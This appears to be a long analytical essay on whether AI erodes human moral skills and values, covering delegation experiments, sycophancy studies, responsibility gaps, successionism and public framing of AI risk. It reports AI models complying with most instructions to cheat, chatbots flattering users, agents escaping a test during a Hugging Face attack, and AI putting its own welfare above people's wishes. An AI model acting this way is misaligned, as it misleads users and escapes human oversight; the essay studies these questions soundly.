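There is little direct evidence that moral deskilling is happening. Žnidarič and colleagues found that the literature consists mainly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Most relevant experiments test how people behave while using AI or shortly afterwards, which may differ from how they behave after years of depending on it.

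### Weizenbaum's limit on what computers should decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people should keep making some decisions themselves, whatever the evidence about skill. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients.

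In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they could. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement formed by living a human life. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, and objected to putting a computer in any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people.

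His argument is weaker for therapy than for courts. A patient who cannot get a human therapist may reasonably prefer a helpful program to no help. But a prisoner can expect someone to take responsibility for the sentence, and making the program more accurate would not meet that expectation.

### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found in a series of experiments that delegation can make dishonesty easier (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the first two, with 597 and 801 Americans, participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the numbers themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

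| How people made the reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The two experiments gave very similar results, although people in the second could choose whether to delegate and only about half did.

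Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's reluctance to think of themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a one should become a six, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. They get the extra money without having asked for a lie, and can tell other people so. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares the machine to "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability". It also mentions a rent-setting algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its makers had marketed it as a way to raise prices at every opportunity, and a landlord could benefit from such a system without proposing a cartel.

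The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people had to write explicit rules, but it fell by about 20 percentage points, so vague instructions do not explain everything. The result for the dial may exaggerate the dishonesty, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and people choosing at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some people who chose a middle setting may have been unsure what it did, although the result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to profit.

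In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In another experiment, people earned income in a task, with a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of the income and AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent.

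The human and AI agents differed much more. Humans fully obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax task. This supports one part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, that organisations are harder to misuse when they depend on people who may refuse.

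The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the best models, so current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did. The results for the dial and the written rules do not depend on any particular AI model. However, they come from a single session with a few cents at stake, and do not show that people who delegate become less honest in the rest of their lives. After trying both methods in the later experiments, 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

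### Does flattering advice make people less willing to apologise?

Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models supported the poster in 51 per cent of them.

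Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either supported or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who got support rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had supported.

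These experiments did not include a neutral AI for comparison, so criticism may have made people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who used the neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so both results may be correct, but the second gives some reason to doubt that flattery alone caused the whole effect.

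Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement about as much when they were told it came from a human. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm as a chatbot, but few friends are available at any hour and nearly always agree. People also rated the flattering answers as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

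### Do AI companions replace human contact?

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. People who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. But they spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

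Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed less satisfying in comparison with the flattering AI. People who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the flattering AI, the gap was 0.13 points. The fall in satisfaction was small, though, and the trial used dilemmas in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship. Because the trial compared the flattering AI with a neutral one, it also cannot show whether talking to a chatbot is worse than not talking to one.

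Trials suggest that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved it about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching online videos. But in a two-week experiment with new university students, Li and colleagues (2026) found that exchanging messages with a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, while a highly supportive chatbot did no better than a short daily writing task. A fellow student can become a friend, which may explain the difference.

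In a 2025 four-week trial of nearly a thousand people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and socialise less. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

None of these results shows that people became less caring. To find out whether AI companionship makes people less caring, researchers would have to measure how people treat others, for example whether they still listen to an upset friend who has nothing useful to offer them. A chatbot gives its users little practice at this because it does not need their support.

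### What do ordinary conversations with AI contain?

*Who's in Charge?* looks for such problems in everyday use of AI. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who loves a forest might let an AI write their public comment on a plan to clear it, and submit an opinion they don't hold.

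The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. The ratings mostly measure potential because researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what a user really values. For value judgements, a severe rating would apply when a user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI, for instance by saying they trust only its ethical guidance.

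Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

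The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear sign in the sample that anyone's value judgements had been distorted, but people whose values had shifted might not notice.

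In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users had apparently acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training on such ratings could teach a model to encourage dependence. However, the rate of disempowering answers changed little when the researchers used a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, to choose among up to 32 responses.

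The classifications are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person over time. Even a severe case is not evidence of moral deskilling, because the study's definition does not require any loss of ability. A user who sends an AI's apology to a friend may still be able to write one.

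### Who is responsible for an automated decision?

When a machine helps someone make a decision about another person, it may be unclear who should be held responsible for the decision. The developer could not have predicted the result in that case, and the user may not understand how the system reached it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

A group of Uber drivers took the company to court in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts, costing them their work, because its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for several of the drivers, the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had to explain the decisions to them. European data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and a nominal human check did not exempt Uber from that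 restriction.

The court easily identified a responsible company, but no person had seriously considered whether the accusation was fair before the drivers lost their work. Lending can create a similar problem when a bank relies on another firm's credit score, because each can refer a rejected applicant to the other. The European Union's highest court addressed this in December 2023 by ruling that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

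In war, people may rely on AI when deciding whether to kill. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that machines can take over tasks but never responsibility, which people can only redistribute among themselves. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, a detail that could make a human officer hesitate.

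Wood and Rebera nevertheless give a reason why carefully delegating some military decisions could protect moral judgement. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think properly about decisions that put people's lives at risk. They recommend using a system that people cannot understand only if it clearly improves matters and neither simpler systems nor human colleagues can do the job.

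Wood and Rebera's proposal requires commanders to recognise when their own judgement is failing, which may be hardest when they are exhausted. Armed forces could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which tasks a commander may delegate. The proposal also conflicts with Vallor's concern about practice. Wood and Rebera accept that experienced commanders judge well with less effort than novices, but novices may need to practise on many of the routine decisions that a machine would take over.

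### Can conversations with AI improve how people think and behave?

In some experiments, AI has helped people to give up false beliefs or treat opponents better. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. AI therefore need not flatter its users, although a model this persuasive might also convince people of something false.

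Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online conversation. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase messages before sending them. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect their opponents' right to express their views, without changing anyone's position on guns. It is less clear whether people would write as considerately after they stopped using the assistant.

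### Which effects last?

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs has the best evidence of lasting beyond the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction over three weeks, but their participants were still using the AI, so the effect might fade after they stopped or grow over years of use. Köbis and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured what people did or intended in a single session, and did not check whether they were less honest the following week or eventually apologised.

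Researchers could test moral deskilling directly with a design like that of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which measured doctors' performance before, during and after they used AI. They could ask trainee managers or social workers to handle difficult cases alone, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser for a year, and then have everyone work alone again. Experienced professionals who did not know which trainees had used the AI could judge whether each trainee had noticed who might be harmed, listened to the people involved and taken responsibility for their decisions.

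## When is a change in human values a loss?

Values have always changed, and people are now glad of many of the changes. Aristotle defended slavery as natural and just for some people, and hardly anybody agrees with him today. Augustine saw curiosity as a temptation and called it a lust of the eyes, but scientists treat it as a virtue. Defining value erosion as the weakening of values that people would want to keep is only a start, because slaveholders wanted to keep theirs. A useful theory has to explain why ending slavery was an improvement and losing compassion would not be.

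Four tests might distinguish a loss from other changes in values: whether people would endorse the change on reflection, whether it came about through reasoning or through pressure and manipulation, whether people could reverse it, and whether it is bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

### Comparing the tests

Asking whether people would approve of a change in values on reflection works fairly well for the abolition of slavery, since many of slavery's defenders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. It works badly for a loss of compassion, because someone who had stopped caring about others might think it over calmly and be glad, having lost the feeling that would have made them object. Approval is more convincing if people would give it both before and after the change, and if it includes the people with most at stake, such as the enslaved people who approved of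 abolition before it happened.

Judging a change by how it happened avoids this problem, but pressure does not always make a change bad. Slavery ended partly through revolts and a civil war, which forced slaveholders to give up something they valued. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) suggests a finer distinction among preferences that people form under unjust social pressure and then sincerely endorse. Suppose a family punishes a child for wanting anything for herself, and she grows up truly preferring to give her things away. It still seems wrong to accept her gifts. Pettigrew contrasts her with Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because society and a partner penalise childlessness. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and Pettigrew thinks Holt could validly consent to having another. Both people faced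 unjust pressure, but Holt paid attention to parenthood itself and had room to make up their own mind about it.

It is often easier to tell whether people could reverse a change in values than whether the change is a loss. But being irreversible makes a mistake more serious without showing that the change was a mistake. Most people would be glad if the abolition of slavery could never be undone. Reversibility matters more when nobody is sure whether a change is good. Preventing change can also do harm, since a machine that had preserved the values of 1750 would have preserved slavery. The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

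Losses are easiest to identify on the view that some changes in values are bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Slavery was wrong even where the law and the owners approved of it, and people without compassion would leave others to suffer even if nobody minded. It is harder to agree on what else is bad regardless of opinion. Serene Khader, whose work Ingrid Robeyns discusses in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, relies only on a vague idea of basic flourishing, because cultures agree more about that than about the good life in general.

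### A generation that gives up research

Imagine a country in 2060 where AI makes nearly all the discoveries and almost nobody under 30 wants to do research. Young people there say AI does it better, and they are happy with their lives.

Students who choose not to do research might well endorse that choice on reflection, but most of them have never tried research, so they know little about what they are giving up. A student's decision to breed horses would be better evidence if she had first spent a year on a research problem of her own. Elderly scientists might disapprove, but their pride and status depended on research, so their judgement isn't neutral.

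It matters a great deal how the young people lost interest. Some may have tried research and found it dull, while others may have wanted to do it but found no university that would pay them. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a patient agrees to a very risky operation because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives have value. This suggests a less visible way that young people could lose interest in research. If schools taught that a discovery matters only for its results, students would reasonably conclude that human research was worthless once AI produced better results. Nobody would have coerced them, but they would have had no other way to think about it.

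The change might also become hard to reverse sooner than people expected. Suppose the country starts with 70,000 researchers, spread evenly over 35-year careers, and then recruits no more. It loses 2,000 a year, so after 25 years it still has 20,000. But if a beginner needs ten years with an experienced researcher, training would have to restart by about then, because the youngest researchers would be ten years from retirement. Books and AI tutors might extend the deadline, but people using the tutors would be relying on AI to teach them the skills they might need to check its work.

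Whether the change is bad in itself depends on how far it goes. Most people in history did no research, and many lived well, so it is hard to argue that basic flourishing requires a research career. A wider loss of curiosity and judgement would be more serious, because people who cannot tell when a doctor or politician is misleading them are easier to harm.

The young people have therefore done nothing wrong by leaving research. But their country has lost something if they never had a real chance to find out whether they liked it, if the habit of inquiry disappeared along with the career, or if nobody could take up the work again.

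### Why contentment settles little

People's happiness after their values change doesn't show that they lost nothing. The philosopher Jon Elster explained why in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who judges outcomes by whether people get what they want would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. A preface to the book considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt to everything and so whatever anyone does to them satisfies them.

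Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. Most people in 1750 and most people in 1850 might have preferred life in their own time, so asking each generation whether it was content would not show which was better off. A survey comparing scientists in 2020 with horse breeders in 2060 could be inconclusive for the same reason.

Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, doubted that anything was wrong with most adaptation. People tend to acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they can't, and he asked why they shouldn't. He thought the fox was irrational because it deluded itself about the grapes, but someone in 1850 could like knick-knacks more and poaching less than his ancestors did without deluding himself.

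*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that adaptation undermines people's autonomy when its explanation has to stay hidden from them, which offers a way to separate these cases. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because they are out of reach. Someone who knows what she can't have and deliberately cultivates other interests doesn't need to hide her reasons from herself, and Colburn thinks this can even support her autonomy. A young person in 2060 who says "I would have loved to discover something, but I can't compete, so I took up horses" has lost an opportunity without being deceived. One who insists that discovery was always overrated may resemble the fox.

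There is some evidence that circumstances shape ambitions in this way. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of British people born in 1970, which found that among those who could stay in full-time education at 16, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who finds only limited support for the general claim that people adapt to hardship. She also repeats Khader's warnings that outsiders may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A scientist visiting the horse breeders could make all of these mistakes. The breeders' contentment isn't a sign of loss, though it doesn't prove that nothing has been lost.

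### Whose values count?

The same change can look like a loss in one culture and not in another. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million online decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. People in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia favored saving the young over the old much less strongly than people elsewhere did. Cultures may differ just as much over whether curiosity matters more than harmony or piety, and a company that trains a model for all of them has to take some position.

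Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, instead of waiting for someone to discover the true moral theory. He discussed three ways to find such principles. One is to start from beliefs that already overlap, such as support for human rights. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

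Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) later tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, some of whom started in a worse position. Those who did not know their own position more often wanted the AI to help the worst-off first, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it would affect them. This is modest evidence that people can agree on a rule without sharing a morality, although the studies used a simple game with small stakes.

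These methods differ in how well they would protect the generation in the example. Human rights forbid slavery but don't require anyone to be curious. A vote would reflect the preferences people had adapted to and leave out those not yet born. The veil does better if people also don't know which generation they will belong to. Someone who might be born in 2030 or 2090 would have good reason to let the people of 2060 give up research, but not to let them make research impossible for later generations.

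### Should human control last at all?

Some thinkers hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, a view called successionism. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a peaceful version of it in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a time and then seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought very little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

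Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He accepts that some outcomes could be bad, but he wants people to avoid "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first. He says we can choose whether to be proud of AIs as our offspring or horrified by them. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

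Sutton's four claims, if true, are reasons to expect succession, but they don't show that it would be good. The fourth is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people do not run most countries. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that kinship with our successors was not enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Someone in tsarist Russia who wanted change would still have been wise to ask what kind. Patel suggested teaching AI honesty and integrity, as parents teach their children without planning their careers. Sutton agreed with much of this and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because an inevitable succession would happen to billions of people whether or not they agreed.

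The economist Robin Hanson goes further in treating AIs as family, calling them "literally our descendants" in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He argues that most of what people now pass on is culture rather than DNA, and that developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, which the AIs will pass on in turn. In his view, fighting AIs for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, even very different ones.

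Hanson adds, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, that "our default future was never going to be aligned" even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, a pace he expects to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring a thousand years' worth of change. People could then come into conflict with more powerful descendants who did not share their values. He hopes the older minds might retire on their investments, but admits nothing guarantees it.

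Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a debate in which Hanson's opponent said that core values such as happiness had changed far less than others. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today.

His appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of the case. Natural selection does not favour contraception either, and people have not concluded that they are wrong to use it. His point about change without AI is much better, because it removes the assumption that human descendants would be safe simply because they were human. It also fits the more moderate position Barnett takes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He would grant AIs with different values some control of the future, as people do with their children, which is compatible with people keeping a place in it.

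### Replies to successionism

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that anyone who tries to control the values of future generations should feel uncomfortable about it. But he thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have human-like values. An employee can fit in without sharing the company's values. And if human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, that would be a reason to take more care over the drift.

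Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix everyone's values. Carlsmith replies that nearly anyone, including a future race that loved suffering, would be glad of whatever process produced them. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would have been glad of how values changed. Aristotle might have been, if somebody had shown him why slavery was wrong. If the Greeks would still have been horrified after full reflection, as Hanson seems to believe, their example gives people today little reason to welcome a future that would horrify them.

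Carlsmith also sees a danger in fearing AI. Someone who distrusts any mind whose values differ even slightly from their own will soon distrust other people too, and may end up wanting to control everything. He would rather draw on the ways people already live with those who disagree, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and a balance of power. He doesn't think these alone are enough to secure a good future.

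Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, and posthumanism, which questions whether humanity should remain the centre or the standard (paragraphs 115 to 117). The Vatican had already said in *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements. Catholics base this on the belief that God created people in his image, but many atheists also think that a Nobel laureate has no greater right to live than anyone else. If they are right, a successor would not deserve humanity's place merely by being more intelligent.

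This reply is stronger against Sutton's pride in progress than against Barnett. It shows that people still deserve their place if AI outperforms them, but it doesn't rule out that an AI could deserve one too. People could keep the power to steer AI and still owe something to AIs that could suffer.

### What would be left to do?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines that people have avoided all these dangers and live in a "solved world", where technology has matured, politics works well and machines can do everything useful. Losing paid work would be only the shallow part of the problem. Many leisure activities would also lose their practical purpose, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy. Few people would jog for their health if a pill did more good, and a parent might wonder whether to read a bedtime story if a robot read it better.

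He finds several things that could still make life worth living. People could feel pleasure, have rich experiences such as understanding something true or beautiful, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game. Someone who aims to climb a mountain on foot, for example, can't achieve that by taking a helicopter. Other purposes might come from relationships and traditions, as when a friend wants a song from you in particular and would not be satisfied with a better one from a machine.

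Mathematicians could still enjoy proving and understanding theorems, but medical research would fare worse as a human pursuit. A doctor who insisted on finding a cure herself, when a machine could find it that afternoon, would be making her patients wait for the sake of her own enjoyment. People could therefore stay curious after the world's problems were solved, but they would have far fewer chances to help others through their curiosity. Human care would remain more useful where people wanted it from a particular person.

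This is a good answer to the fear that people would have nothing left to live for, but it does much less to show whether they could recognise a loss. Bostrom's utopians could use technology to alter their own desires and remove boredom directly, so they could be content with almost anything, which makes Elster's problem as severe as possible. Their approval would mean more if they could also try life without the alterations and choose again.

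The survival of these purposes also doesn't address the fear of losing control, because Bostrom assumes a world where that problem no longer exists.

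## How do the different sides present the worry in public?

Most people hear about the dangers of AI from politicians, clergy, campaigners and company heads, who describe the same events very differently. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as making some aspects of a situation more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, the moral judgement it deserves and its remedy. Framing doesn't require saying anything false. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one speaker could stress that the agents escaped their test and call for a halt to training. Another could stress OpenAI's carelessness and call for stricter liability, and a third could blame the race between companies and call for a change in who owns them.

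Wolf's column combined the fear of losing control with the fear of losing human values. Many speakers concentrate on one of the two:

| Frame | Main problem | Main culprits | Remedy | Half of the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superhuman AI that nobody can control | Everyone racing to build it | An international halt | Control |
| Human dignity | Machines that judge people while nobody answers for the result | Those who put power or profit first | International institutions and limits on delegation | Both |
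| National competition | Falling behind a rival country | Critics and regulators at home | Building faster | Neither |
| Control with development | Unsafe AI and unequal access to it | Countries that shut others out | Cooperation through the United Nations | Both |
| Corporate power | Private ownership of AI | Large companies | Public or worker control | Both |
| Opposition to transhumanism | Technology that replaces or remakes people | A technological elite | Bans and lawsuits | Mostly values |
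| Harm to judgement | Abilities that fade through reliance on AI | Uncritical users and institutions | More careful use | Values |

### Extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put this case most starkly in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI through training and cannot choose its goals precisely, so a superintelligence would probably have different goals from people. Even without hostility toward people, it could take the energy and materials they need to live. Developers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of powerful computer chips and, as a last resort, military force against a country that breaks the ban.

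Some people who have worked at the companies present the worry in the same way, but with less certainty. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes Coxon's warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is far below the near-certainty in the book's title, though hardly any other industry would accept such a risk.

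The argument is easiest to challenge on its assumption that people get only one attempt. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from serious but non-fatal failures, and companies have already added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. But such lessons may not be enough. Common Dreams quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that smarter models work with higher-level concepts, in situations less and less like their training, so the values they learned may not carry over.

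In this frame, human values matter mainly as something an AI needs to have. Whether people might lose them hardly comes up.

### Human dignity

On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV told scientists at the Vatican that the future of AI was not predetermined, so people had a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes reject them (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He criticised those who treat AI merely as a race for thinking about the finish line and forgetting the people left behind. He preferred a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

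The Pope also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He argued that this would leave people harmed by AI to confront "a faceless entity", as quoted in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, in the newsletter Letters from Leo, which supports the Pope, connects his position to Megan Garcia, whom he met in 2025. Her 14-year-old son had died after months of conversations with a chatbot. If the law treated a chatbot as responsible for its own acts, a company could blame the chatbot when a family asked who was responsible.

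Pope Leo XIV expresses both the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of losing human values. TGcom24's *Papa Leone XIV* reports that he asked whether people would be able to control these machines in future, or might become victims of their own inventions. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, a passage from his encyclical reprinted by an Indian newspaper, he warns that ready-made answers can weaken personal creativity and judgement. Responsibility connects the two fears, because a person who no longer judges for himself cannot properly answer for what a machine does.

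The extinction frame was also present at the October meeting, which the Future of Life Institute helped to organise. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a high probability that everyone on Earth would die if the leading developers succeeded in building superhuman machines. People who use either frame can support the same policy but differ over what would count as success. A perfectly obedient system that put innocent people on a list of suspects would not threaten anyone's survival, but it would still reduce a person to data, which Leo condemned.

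Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, also opposes rights for AI, though mainly to keep AI under human control. Common Dreams quotes his argument that an AI trained to think it might be conscious and deserve independence could put its own welfare above people's wishes and would be much harder to contain.

Evangelical leaders have used similar language. The Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission declared in a 2019 statement of principles that God made only humans in his image, and that people should never assign moral agency to a machine. In a May 2025 letter to Trump, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez supported AI that cures diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their letter comes closer than the 2019 statement to joining the fear of losing control with the fear of losing human values. In July 2024, leaders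 from 11 religions met in Hiroshima and endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from 2020. The Rome Call deals mostly with fairness, transparency and accountability, and contains little about machines that resist correction.

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of the data company Palantir, has attacked Leo's position in religious terms. According to Letters from Leo, he called the Pope "a useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party, and has warned in lectures that a global regulator would serve the Antichrist. A better criticism is that Leo says little about how to create the institutions he wants. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that he considers creating them the most urgent task, since the ethical principles are already known. Leo had urged governments meeting in Geneva to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. It took them 13 years of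 discussion to agree, on 21 November, to start drawing up rules, and The Science Diplomat reported that they left open whether the rules would be binding.

His argument about personhood is also incomplete. Companies are already legal persons, which often makes them easier to sue. A legislature could give an AI system a similar status and require its owner to insure it. But company law also shields shareholders from many of a company's debts, which is close to what Leo fears.

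### National competition

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for AI data centres (Roytburg, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026). That afternoon he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview and assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over.

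Trump says that the danger is China winning, and that Americans who spread alarm are helping China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put the warnings in the same class as climate change, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. His adviser David Sacks had already described AI alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

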